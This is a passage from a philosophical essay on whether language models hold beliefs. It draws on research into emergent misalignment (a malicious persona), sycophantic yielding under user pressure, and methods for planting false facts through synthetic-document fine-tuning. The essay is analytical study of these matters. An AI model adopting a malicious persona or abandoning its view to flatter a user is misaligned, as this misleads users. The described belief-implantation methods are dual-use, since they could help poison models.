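Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two candidates that depend on personas. They use "persona" more narrowly than the persona reading does, to mean a stable set of dispositions that recurs across conversations and makes sense as a character with its own beliefs and values. Their main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in general. Different kinds of narrow training push models' activations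 in nearly the same direction, as though the models already had a malicious persona to adopt. Beckmann and Butlin think activations may tend to settle into a few regions, one for the helpful assistant, one for this malicious character and perhaps one for a character that claims to be conscious.

On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces one persona, in every conversation where that persona appears. The implications of both views for Ruth and Owen depend on whether Ruth's arguments brought out a new persona.

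The persona in Ruth's chat may not have changed. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from shallow roles, and note that a model can play Darwin without having a Darwin persona. A moral sceptic could be another such role, or the assistant persona might have a new opinion. But carefully constructed conversations, for instance about risky financial advice, can make a model fully adopt the malicious persona. We could test for this by asking the assistant in Ruth's chat an unrelated question, such as whom it would invite to dinner. One maliciously trained model chose Hitler. If Ruth's assistant named the sort of guests that Owen's would, we would have little reason to think its persona had changed.

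Beckmann and Butlin tried a more direct test on Qwen 3 32B, an open model. They took a conversation that had led the model to talk as if it were conscious and shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies about 15% along the direction associated with the assistant. Then they asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a language model every time with it. The experiment was small and used only one conversation, but the method would be useful in Ruth's chat. If the assistant persona returned and the denial about torture remained, the denial would be the assistant's own opinion.

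The believer may instead be a character outside the model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such a character may emerge as a user and a model each predict what the other will do. They rely on Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which lets us describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. On their view, the character has the beliefs we ascribe to it if ascribing them lets us predict the conversation efficiently and no description of the computation does this as well. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, has no beliefs, because we can predict what a volleyball does without ascribing any to it.

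*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that an ordinary fictional character such as Frodo can't respond to his readers, whereas a chatbot replies to what its user says.

Keeling and Street don't count a character as a mind just because it helps to predict behaviour. If two friends play Dungeons and Dragons as a ruthless queen and a subservient bard, the queen's temper helps to predict the game, but the players' own minds explain it more simply, so there are two minds at the table, not four. They reject the same conclusion about chatbot characters. However, anyone who already credits Ruth's thread with beliefs can say that the sceptic is only a character the thread plays, as the queen is for her player.

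If we take the assistant's answers at face value, the candidates give quite different counts:

| Believer | Number in the two chats | Beliefs about torture for fun at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | One | No single view |
| Thread | Two | Ruth's: not wrong; Owen's: wrong |
| Instance-persona, if Ruth's arguments brought out a new persona | Three, one of them no longer active | Ruth's new one: not wrong; Owen's: wrong |
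| Model-persona, if they did | Two | The assistant: wrong; the new persona: not wrong |
| Model-persona, if they didn't | One | Wrong in one chat, not wrong in the other |
| Character | At least two | Ruth's: not wrong; Owen's: wrong |

### What a quasi-belief requires

Chalmers avoids claiming that threads have beliefs. In a passage that Congdon quotes, he says a system has a quasi-belief whenever it would count as having the corresponding belief under an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour. An interpretationist would define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Because the definition depends only on behaviour, a quasi-belief doesn't require any particular internal representation or any conscious experience.

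The definition leaves open whether a system with a quasi-belief also has a belief. Schwitzgebel's belief\* leaves open only whether the believer must be conscious, while quasi-belief also leaves open whether behaviour is ever enough for belief. Ruth and Owen have quasi-beliefs as well as beliefs, so a quasi-belief isn't an inferior kind of belief. Saying that models have "only" quasi-beliefs adds a claim that the definition doesn't support.

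Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. Congdon complains that the term misses what is new about language models, since ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could also be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. But such a broad term is useful if we only want to predict what the assistant will say next, because two people who disagree about machine minds can agree that Owen's thread quasi-believes that torture is wrong.

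Quasi-belief is less help with Ruth's thread, which may quasi-believe what it told her, or may quasi-believe the opposite and quasi-desire to please her. We can't use its verdict on the story to tell which, because by then the conversation had shown what Ruth wanted to hear. If both interpretation schemes are appropriate, the definition seems to give the thread two opposite quasi-beliefs. If only the better scheme counts and the two are tied, it is indeterminate which quasi-belief the thread has. So quasi-belief makes attributions easier to justify without making them determinate. It removes only the doubt about whether something that may feel nothing and may lack suitable representations can believe anything.

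*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) would drop the prefix. It argues that belief, unlike consciousness, is a fairly undemanding state, so our ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs to language models is some reason to think they have them, unless we find a reason against it. Even if this is right, both interpretations of Ruth's thread remain possible, though they would then be about beliefs.

### Readings that are true together

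Some of the disagreement about the torture exchange disappears once we say who the believer is. In *King Lear*, Lear wrongly believes that his daughter Cordelia doesn't love him, but the actor playing Lear doesn't believe this. We can say that Lear is mistaken and that the actor is playing a part without contradicting ourselves.

Suppose the trained model has no moral views of its own and produces a sceptical character in Ruth's chat. The character is wrong about torture, and the trained model is playing a persona. The error and persona readings are then both correct, and there is a fact of the matter about each. They seemed to conflict because "the model" refers to the character in the error reading and to the trained model in the persona reading.

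Compliance is harder to combine with error in this way, because compliance requires a single believer to keep the old belief and say the opposite. If a new persona speaks to Ruth while the assistant persona goes on condemning torture in Owen's chat, the old belief survives, but the persona that holds it isn't the one denying it, so neither persona is complying in this sense. If one thread both holds the belief and speaks, the compliance reading contradicts the error reading, because that thread can't still believe that torture is wrong and have sincerely given the belief up, unless "belief" refers to two different states, as pluralists hold.

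Naming the believer settles disagreements between people who were talking about different things. If two people both mean Ruth's thread and still disagree, they need evidence about that thread, such as how the assistant would reply in it if Ruth seemed to change her mind.

### What "the model" refers to

Ruth complains to Owen that "the model thinks torture is fine". She may mean the thread she argued with, the assistant persona or the program the company sells. People use the word "book" in a similar way. A librarian who says that a book has water damage means one copy, and a critic who says that the same book is overrated means the work. We rarely notice the difference because the context makes clear which one the speaker means.

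The same may be true of models. Before releasing a model, its developer wants to know how often it will end up denying that torture is wrong, which is a question about the trained model across many chats. Ruth wonders whether to trust its next answer, so she needs to know about her thread. A researcher studying emergent misalignment is interested in personas. Beckmann and Butlin cite an argument by Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts, and Shanahan's suggestion that what a model's "I" refers to may vary in the same way.

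If our purposes determine what counts as the believer, the right answer about "the model" varies with context but can still be definite in each one. Ruth's purpose may be too unclear to determine this, and then her complaint may be neither true nor false. But that would be because what she meant by "the model" was unclear, and she could clarify it by saying that she was talking about her chat.

An interpretationist can say that the right division is whichever one best predicts behaviour, regardless of what we care about. Beckmann and Butlin argue on these grounds that appealing to personas improves on Goldstein and Lederman's account, since a wish to be helpful, honest and harmless wouldn't lead us to expect a model to start talking as if it were conscious. But the division that best predicts Ruth's next reply may not best predict a thousand other chats, so we still have to say what we want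 to predict.

Chalmers's criteria don't clearly favor one candidate either. As Beckmann and Butlin list them, whatever we are talking to should really process our messages, persist through the conversation, have coherent beliefs and desires, have the ones it seems to have, and be a unified system. A thread does well on persistence, but a persona is more coherent. Chalmers says that persona-based individuals would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified", and the list doesn't rank these criteria.

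If one of these candidates could suffer, neither our purposes nor our choice of words would determine which one it was. Beckmann and Butlin think that any such being would probably be an agent with coherent preferences, which favours personas. Someone who thinks that belief also requires a real subject will say that one candidate is the believer and the others are convenient ways of talking. Nothing in the two chats shows which candidate that would be.

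### Whether there are too many believers

Contradictions between copies are a problem for the model-persona view. Beckmann and Butlin imagine that two users talk to the same persona and give it credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event. A single mind then seems to believe both a claim and its denial. They reply that the persona is more like a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences than like a person who believes both at once. On their view, the mind has branches that start from the same point and never learn of each other. They compare it to an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*, whose captors run several digital copies of him at once.

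The reply works better for their example than for Ruth and Owen. Ruth's and Owen's chats contained the same objections in a different order, so the assistant had no better evidence in one than in the other. We also can't say whether the assistant persona believes that torture is wrong without specifying the chat. On any subject where the branches differ, the model-persona view has to separate beliefs by conversation, just as the thread view does. It has an advantage only on subjects where the branches agree.

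A belief can be real even if it is short-lived, so being confined to one conversation doesn't rule it out. Congdon notes that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and he would rather speak of a "hyper-contextual prediction" than of a psychological state. But people have brief beliefs too. A woman may believe for two minutes that she has left the oven on, run home because of it and find that she hasn't. Ruth's thread also need not be brief, since she could reopen the chat next month and the same model would recompute nearly the same activations from the transcript. GPT-4 used Lederman and Mahowald's name "Marion Starlight" consistently for Robespierre, though the name had that meaning in only one conversation. In a real chat, a bigger problem would be that the user's next message could reverse the belief. The invented case avoids this only because it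 stipulates that both answers held.

The most serious objection is that philosophers add believers to get rid of contradictions. Nobody suggests that there are two Juliets, one who defends racial equality and one who doubts her black students, and even philosophers who describe people as fragmented give each person one mind. If every contradiction created a new believer, no believer could contradict itself, and coherence would be no evidence that we had found the right one. The division could continue down to single tokens. Congdon expects that a program could alternate between two models from one token to the next and still produce sensible replies, so he thinks that threads, if they exist at all, exist at that level. If each such thread were a believer, it wouldn't last long enough to change its mind in response to an argument.

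To answer the charge, we need reasons for dividing believers that don't depend on the contradiction itself. We have a good reason to separate Ruth's chat from Owen's, because nothing written in one reaches the other. We would separate them even if the assistant had agreed with itself in both. Within Ruth's chat, the later replies draw on the earlier ones, including the answer that torture is wrong. Beckmann and Butlin concede that this continuity is a real problem for the instance-persona view. They compare the case to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories, and most people think he was the same person.

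To count two believers in Ruth's chat, we would need signs of a wider change than one new opinion, such as malicious answers to unrelated questions. We would also need better evidence that personas have natural boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for this partial, and the only systematic map of the space between personas comes from one study of three open models. For now, it is more reasonable to count one believer in each chat, if there are any. That doesn't settle whether the believer in Ruth's chat changed its mind or is humouring her.

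## False facts planted by training and then challenged

Ruth and Owen can only guess what the assistant believed before they argued with it. Researchers have less to guess about when they plant the belief themselves. They can choose a falsehood that a model used to reject, train the model to assert it, and then try to talk the model out of it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in language models and then challenged them. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). Their main method, synthetic-document fine-tuning, gives a finished chatbot further training on invented texts that take the falsehood for granted. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which bakers do this. A language model generates ideas for documents that might exist in such a world, such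 as textbooks and news articles, then writes 40,000 of them and revises them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict these texts, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. They didn't ask the model about baking during this training or reward it for an answer.

The researchers therefore knew which false facts they had trained into the model, but not what state the training had left it in. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether a model holds a planted belief is the same problem as checking whether it holds any other. The model may be playing someone who holds the belief, or may hold it only in some contexts.

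### Three measures of depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They measure it in three ways.

Generality is how widely the model uses the fact. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The last two questions didn't mention baking temperatures.

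A planted fact is robust if it survives scrutiny and challenge. To test this, the researchers told the model that its latest training contained a falsehood and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. They also showed it a passage containing the planted claim and asked it to find the mistake. In another test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

The third measure is whether the model's activations for the planted claim resemble those for things it knows. The planted claim passed the standard test if a truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, classified it as true and the correct claim as false. In a stricter test, the researchers searched for any direction in the activations that would reveal planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and also tested 20 facts they had not planted. They trained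 the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Including planted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting recent training.

For the first two measures, another language model classified each answer as fitting the false world, fitting the real one, or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous answers. Dropping them is sensible for comparing training methods, but it removes some of the answers that matter most here. A model that gave ambiguous answers to half the questions and false answers to the rest would score 100%.

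### What held and what broke

Document training did well on generality and robustness for most of the facts. In one of these cases, the researchers planted the claim that Kansans had voted 52% to 48% in August 2022 for an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. Voters had actually rejected it. Even after the model was told that its training contained a falsehood, it repeated that the amendment had passed. When asked to find the mistake in a passage about the vote, it objected to a minor detail of the resulting abortion ban and again affirmed the false result.

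Slocum and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One changed the weights directly, to replace the model's link between cakes and 350°F with a link to 450°F. This method did poorly throughout and often implanted one aspect of a claim without its consequences. The other put the claim in the prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted model used the claim in its work and reasoning, and the standard probe usually classified the claim as true. But the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. In the Kansas case, as soon as it was told to answer according to what it believed, it said that voters had defeated the amendment.

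The probe result is surprising because Sturgeon and colleagues found that truth readings in the same model hardly changed when a prompt gave it the role of a historical figure. Presenting a claim as fact in a prompt may affect these readings more than assigning the model a role.

Slocum and colleagues compared the document-trained model with an unmodified model told to pretend that a planted claim was true. The pretending model readily gave the false answer to ordinary questions. When a false answer would have caused real harm, it gave it much less often than the document-trained model did, at least for technical falsehoods and invented events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The document-trained model behaved more like someone who had been misinformed, which is hard to explain if it was only pretending.

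The most blatant falsehoods were brittle. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the false law in physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. (The researchers put the cake fact in this group too, perhaps because the full version also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.)

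The stricter probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. So the planted facts that most resembled knowledge were mainly those that conflicted little or not at all with what the model had already learned. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, however, because the probe was partly responding to language about surprise, and the invented documents kept describing their claims as unexpected.

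Treating robustness as a sign of belief is also problematic, because Zimmerman and Gendler expect beliefs to respond to evidence, and the document-trained models responded to it oddly. They accepted most claims even when every training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. When the researchers pointed out conflicts with other facts, the models usually found a vague way to keep the claim. They gave up the planted claim much more often when shown a web search result that described the real world in detail. But a search result supporting a falsehood misled an unmodified model about as easily, so this may not have been a proper response to evidence. Facts learned in ordinary training are not very robust against such text either, so we can't demand that a planted belief survive it.

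### A fact supplied in the prompt

Training a new model for every false fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on synthetic documents about many falsehoods, putting the relevant falsehood before each document, and then tested it on falsehoods it had never trained on. They counted the model as believing a falsehood only if it acted on the claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time with the original model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts.

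In questions about consequences and in rough estimates, the new model used most kinds of claim nearly as often as models trained on documents about the one claim being tested, but it gave way more often than they did when challenged. In one test, a user asked whether the claim was accurate, then asked the model if it was sure, and finally said that authoritative references stated the opposite. On a set of 80 false facts, the original model asserted the claim throughout in 0.6% of conversations and the new model in 47%.

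To see whether the new model was internally rejecting the claims, Sutradhar and Roger translated its middle-layer activations into words and counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false claim in the prompt and 0.007 after a true one. The new model averaged 0.013 after false claims and 0.010 after true ones. Its activations therefore showed little sign that it registered these claims as false, even though it failed to maintain them in about half of the conversations.

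This makes it less plausible that the new model was merely complying when it accepted the claims, since nothing in these readings suggests that it kept the old belief and hid it. But giving up the claims more easily doesn't show that it believed them less sincerely. When a claim is in the prompt, the model can see where it came from and reconsider that source if someone objects. The document-trained model has no record of where it learned about cakes. Similarly, people who remember a claim but forget that they read it in an unreliable newspaper may defend it more firmly than if they remembered the source, even if they weren't more convinced to begin with.

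For the same reason, counting every mention of the prompt as a failure to believe is odd. People who say "according to the encyclopedia" usually believe what they report. The rule makes a large difference for a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights. After training, this model acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger think this larger model was mostly following the prompt. They may be right, but the citations alone don't show whether the model was only following the prompt or also trusted it.

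Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the smaller model for acting on claims without mentioning where they came from. It then held out in 55% of the conversations, up from 47%. They warn that this training makes their measure harder to trust, because the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

If the chatbot in the torture exchange acquired a new belief, it did so from text in its context window, as these models did. The claim that torture for fun is not wrong also conflicts with much of what a model learns in training, as the false law of gravity does. Both similarities suggest that the belief would be shallow. However, Slocum and colleagues planted only factual claims and say that planting beliefs about values remains untested.

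### Mixed profiles and the case for pluralism

When a model uses a claim widely, defends it and represents it much as it represents what it knows, "Does it believe this?" has a good answer. Anyone who still denied that it did would probably deny that models have beliefs at all. The accounts of belief disagree when the measures come apart:

| What the model does | Representationalist | Dispositionalist | Interpretationist |
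|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and defends the claim; even the stricter probe can't tell it from knowledge | It believes the claim | It believes the claim, or has a belief\* if it lacks experience | It believes the claim |
| Uses and defends the claim; the stricter probe picks it out | Depends on whether the probe detects falsity or only a trace of the training | It believes the claim | It believes the claim |
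| Uses the claim, and a standard probe reads it as true, but drops it when challenged | It may have believed the claim until then | In-between, because the pattern is unstable | Either it changed its mind or it was going along with the prompt |
| Uses the claim in problems but rejects it in criticism | It has a representation that guides only some of its work | In-between | No single set of beliefs fits well |

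A pluralist can argue from the lower rows that using a claim in reasoning, standing by it and representing it as true are different states or capacities, because training can produce one without the others. Each is plausibly part of believing. We can't tell from ordinary talk about belief which to prefer when they conflict, because in people they usually go together. The pluralist concludes that we should attribute each one separately. On this view, the model trained on the false law of gravity uses it as a working premise in calculations but won't endorse it on reflection.

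The weakest step is inferring separate states from separate measures. A fever can show up in a thermometer reading, a flushed face and shivering. Any of these can occur without the others, but we don't conclude that there are three fevers. The false law of gravity might likewise be one belief that doesn't show when the model is told to look for mistakes. As with Moore and Botterill's explanation of Ben's drive towards the closed bridge, we would need independent evidence that the belief was still there. Researchers could look for this evidence by checking whether the representation that guides the model's calculations is also active while the model criticises the law.

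Without such evidence, we can describe the model's profile completely and still have to decide whether to call it a belief. As with Schwitzgebel's crash-prone computer, the sensible choice depends on our purpose. An engineer who wants the model to calculate orbits should treat it as believing the false law, while an editor who wants it to find errors in a physics textbook can treat it as knowing that the law is false.

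### Whether depth can be read as a degree

A realist can reply that a mixed profile shows weak or partial belief. On this view, the model believes the false law of gravity to a definite degree, even if no exact threshold separates believing from not believing.

The reply is easiest to accept if "degree" means confidence, but these experiments don't measure confidence directly. How confident people are in a belief can differ from how firmly they hold it, and how widely they use it is a third matter. A child may be certain that Father Christmas exists and stop believing it after a minute's talk with an older cousin, while a woman who is only fairly sure that she locked the door may stay fairly sure however long her husband questions her.

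The realist might instead combine the measures into one degree of depth. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does something similar on a smaller scale. It reports a "False Fact Alignment" score, the mean of three tests of whether a model accepts a planted fact. Such a score is useful for comparing training runs, but an average can hide important differences between models. Suppose one model always uses a false law in calculations and always rejects it when critiquing it, so that it scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. Another model gives the false answer half the time on both tests. Both average 0.5 and would count as half-believing the law, but once we know the task, we can predict exactly what the first model will do and can only guess what the second will do.

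Scoring a decathlon involves the same difficulty. The points table converts jumps, throws and running times into a definite total, but officials had to decide how many points a long jump is worth compared with a fast race, and a different table could produce a different winner. Depth of belief would be a quantity we discover only if the measures put cases in the same order, so that any reasonable weighting gave the same ranking.

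Slocum and colleagues found that how plausible a false claim seemed to the original model accounted for about 60% of the differences between claims on most of their measures. This is some evidence that the measures belong on a single scale, but measures can share a cause without sharing a scale. A child's age predicts both vocabulary and shoe size, for example, but it wouldn't make sense to average the two. The measures also diverged when Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied training documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description. Models did about as well on direct questions but considerably worse on generality.

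Sutradhar and Roger found that rewarding the model for not mentioning its prompt made it stand by the planted claims more often when a user pushed back, but slightly less often when a question took the truth for granted. Both are tests of robustness, yet they give opposite rankings of which model has the deeper belief, though the differences are small. Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether their reading of the activations predicted which claims the model would stand by. If the reading and the model's behavior measured the same thing, the model should have stood by claims less often when their activations brought up more words for "false", giving a negative correlation. The correlation was +0.03 before the extra training, indistinguishable from zero, and −0.37 afterwards. The first result is weaker evidence against a common scale than it seems, because that model's readings were so low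 for nearly every claim that they varied little.

The training can also alter the instruments. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, the original model's reading was 1.74 words for "false", and their trained models' readings were 0.31 to 0.34. So training had lowered the reading for falsehoods in general. They also asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while models trained on documents about a single falsehood gave it 34%. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a related change in a model with 8 billion weights. Training it on documents claiming that the results of arithmetic vary from place to place narrowed the gap between its average scores for ordinary true and false statements from 0.88 to 0.67, mostly because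 true statements scored lower. A planted claim can therefore look more like knowledge partly because the model has become worse at telling truth from falsehood.

The realist can still say that all these measures track a single strength of belief, each with some error. That would explain why the measures often agree and sometimes don't. On this view, the disagreements are noise and should shrink as researchers add more questions about each fact. The model trained on the false law of gravity is a hard case for this view, because its answers seem to depend on the kind of task, and asking more questions of each kind wouldn't remove that difference.

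## Many questions, one inferred belief: the case for a determinate answer

A realist who thinks that many imperfect measures track one belief can test this idea with a statistical model, as Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, did in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine language models uncertain questions, each in 16 different ways, and checked whether a single hidden number could predict the answers. If it can, the answers fit together much as a believer's would, which is hard to explain if there is no fact about what the model believes.

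### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

The questions came from three subjects, with 500 cases in each. In the first, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out which players are werewolves, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

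Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The model answered with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely" or one of five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second was a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. In the third, missing a sick patient was described as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. Anyone who wants the best result on average should say yes to all three if the probability is above 20%, and no if it is below.

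Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one degree of belief, z, for each case, somewhere between 0 and 1. They also assume that its answers are independent given z, so whatever connects the answers must do so through z. Finally, the chance of a "yes" must rise with z:

logit Pr(yes to question j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where βⱼ > 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A higher α means the model answers yes more readily to that question, and a higher β means its answer depends more sharply on z. To fix the scale, they assume that the probabilities a model states equal z on average.

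Suppose, with invented values, that α is 4 and β is 2 for the decision to screen a patient. If z is 0.2, its logit is −1.39, so the right-hand side is 4 − 2.77 = 1.23, and the model recommends screening with a probability of 77%. If z is 0.05, the probability is 13%. For a bet that gains two points or loses one, suppose α is 1.39 and β is 2, also invented values. The model accepts this bet with a probability of 20% if z is 0.2, and 1% if z is 0.05.

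Suppose we don't know z, and the model recommends screening but declines the bet. Because the answers are independent given z, we can multiply their probabilities. The chance of this pair of answers is 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.62 if z is 0.2, and 0.13 × 0.99 = 0.13 if z is 0.05. If these were the only possible values and we thought them equally likely at first, we should now be 83% confident that z is 0.2. Smolin and Wilder do this with the whole range of values, then use the result to predict the model's other answers.

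### How well one number does

They estimated α and β from one group of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred z from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often the predictions correctly order pairs of cases that got different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. They were still more likely to say yes when z was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

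When Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two subjects and two ways of framing a decision, it still accurately predicted the most capable models' decisions in the third subject and the third framing. Accuracy fell much more for less capable models.

They also tried giving each case a second hidden number, since the answers might reflect two beliefs or dispositions instead of one. This didn't detectably improve the predictions for any of the nine models, and neither did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve.

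These results make a strong case against indeterminacy, at least for an interpretationist. If there were no fact about whether a model thinks a patient is probably ill, it would be a remarkable coincidence that the probability it states in one conversation predicts the bets it accepts in others. Doubts that models have definite beliefs rest largely on their inconsistency, such as ChatGPT 4.5's changing taste in waffles and eggs. If that inconsistency shrinks as models improve, it may be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

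The formula can also explain some apparent contradictions. A model might put the chance of an event at 60% and then refuse a bet on it at two to one. Even so, it may have a definite belief about the event and be reluctant to bet. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, while the strongest models showed little difference. People who dislike risk behave like the weaker models, and we don't doubt that such people have beliefs.

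A sceptic may object that z measures only how ill a patient looks on paper. A points system for kidney disease would also base many recommendations on a single number, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. But that system couldn't be used for Werewolf, whereas in the capable models much the same relation between likelihood and decision held in all three subjects. The sceptic then has to say what else a belief requires. A representationalist can answer that it requires the right kind of internal state, which Smolin and Wilder didn't look for.

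### Beliefs that form during reasoning

All these results come from answers to separate prompts, and a model usually reasons in writing before it answers. To test how much this reasoning mattered, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each subject without naming a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written.

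What Gemma believes about a patient may depend on which reasoning it has just written. For the same patient, it might consistently answer about 15% after one piece of reasoning and about 30% after another. This is context-relative belief rather than indeterminacy, and it fits the view that the believer is the model in a single conversation. However, answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict those given after another.

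### Adding pressure to the test

In these experiments, nobody argued with the models, none of the questions were moral, and each question had only two possible answers. Smolin and Wilder say that belief-based predictions still need testing beyond single decisions. Their results therefore don't cover a conversation like the torture exchange.

Their formula makes the dispute between the error and compliance readings more precise. In the invented example, suppose a user insists the patient is healthy, and the chance that the model recommends screening falls from 77% to 13%. The model's belief could have changed, with z falling from 0.2 to 0.05. Or z could have stayed at 0.2 while α fell from 4 to 0.9, which would mean that the model still thought the patient might be ill but had become less willing to say so. It takes several questions to tell these explanations apart. A lower z should affect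 every answer that depends on whether the patient is ill, whereas compliance should mainly affect answers where the user's wishes are plain.

Researchers could run an experiment that Smolin and Wilder do not propose. They could ask a model about a few hundred claims, each in 16 ways, in calm conversations and again in copies of a conversation where a user has argued against the claim. They could then fit the answers in two ways. The first would give each claim one hidden number for both settings and let pressure change only how readily the model says yes to each kind of question. The second would give each claim separate hidden numbers for the calm and pressured settings. Because the version with more numbers would always fit the original answers at least as well, researchers should compare the two on answers that neither has seen.

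| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| One number predicts both settings, and pressure changes only answers where the user's wishes are plain | Compliance |
| Each setting needs its own number, and the pressured one predicts new answers under pressure well | Error, or a persona with settled views |
| Under pressure, decisions follow the calm number and stated opinions follow the other | Pluralism |
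| No number predicts the answers under pressure | No determinate belief under pressure |

A model that flattered the user very thoroughly would produce the second result, because it would fit every answer to what the user wanted to hear. Some of the questions should therefore come from someone else, or bear on the claim in a way such a model would be unlikely to detect.

Testing moral claims would require further changes. Researchers would have to include contested claims as well as plain ones like "torture for fun is wrong", because z might be close to 1 for all the plain ones in the calm setting, leaving no differences to rank them by. A decision about how to advise a friend would also work better than a bet, since nobody can settle a bet on whether torture is wrong.

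### Two patterns in the same behaviour

Even the interpretation that clearly did best in such an experiment would leave some answers unexplained. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that two different interpretations can then be equally good. He illustrates what a pattern is with six pictures made of dots. A program drew the same black bars in each and then added noise, from 1% in one picture to 50% in another. We can describe the picture with 1% noise briefly, as a row of bars with a few wrong dots. At 50% noise, we have to list every dot.

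On Dennett's view, beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. They are real in roughly the way a centre of gravity is, though nobody could find one by cutting an object open. But one observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and another a complicated pattern with few. Dennett thinks they could then ascribe substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact making one of them right. Unlike Quine's rival translation manuals, Dennett's patterns each have exceptions, and the observers disagree about which behaviour belongs to the pattern and which is noise.

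Suppose we ask 100 more questions of the chatbot that denied that torture for fun is wrong. The error reading and the compliance reading each correctly predict 85 of its answers, but not the same 85. Defenders of each reading can dismiss its 15 failures as noise. If the readings stayed tied however many questions we asked, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which one is true.

Even if the two readings tie, a third description might predict better than either. Suppose the error reading failed mostly on requests for advice and the compliance reading mostly on requests for an opinion. Someone could then predict more by using each reading where it works. This would be a form of pluralism, with one belief behind the advice and another behind the opinions. We would be left with Dennett's kind of indeterminacy only if the failures followed no rule. Smolin and Wilder looked for a richer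 description of this sort by trying a second hidden number, and its failure suggests that one pattern was enough for kidneys, werewolves and experiments.

That doesn't show what produces the pattern. Dennett contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who would trust such a pattern only if it came from a hidden process in which the beliefs exist in pure form before noise partly obscures them. Smolin and Wilder's equations have the structure Fodor wants, with a definite z behind the noisy answers. But such equations can fit behaviour whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to z. If Dennett is right, we can say that the model has the belief without first finding anything that does.

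### Whether talk of confidence is literal

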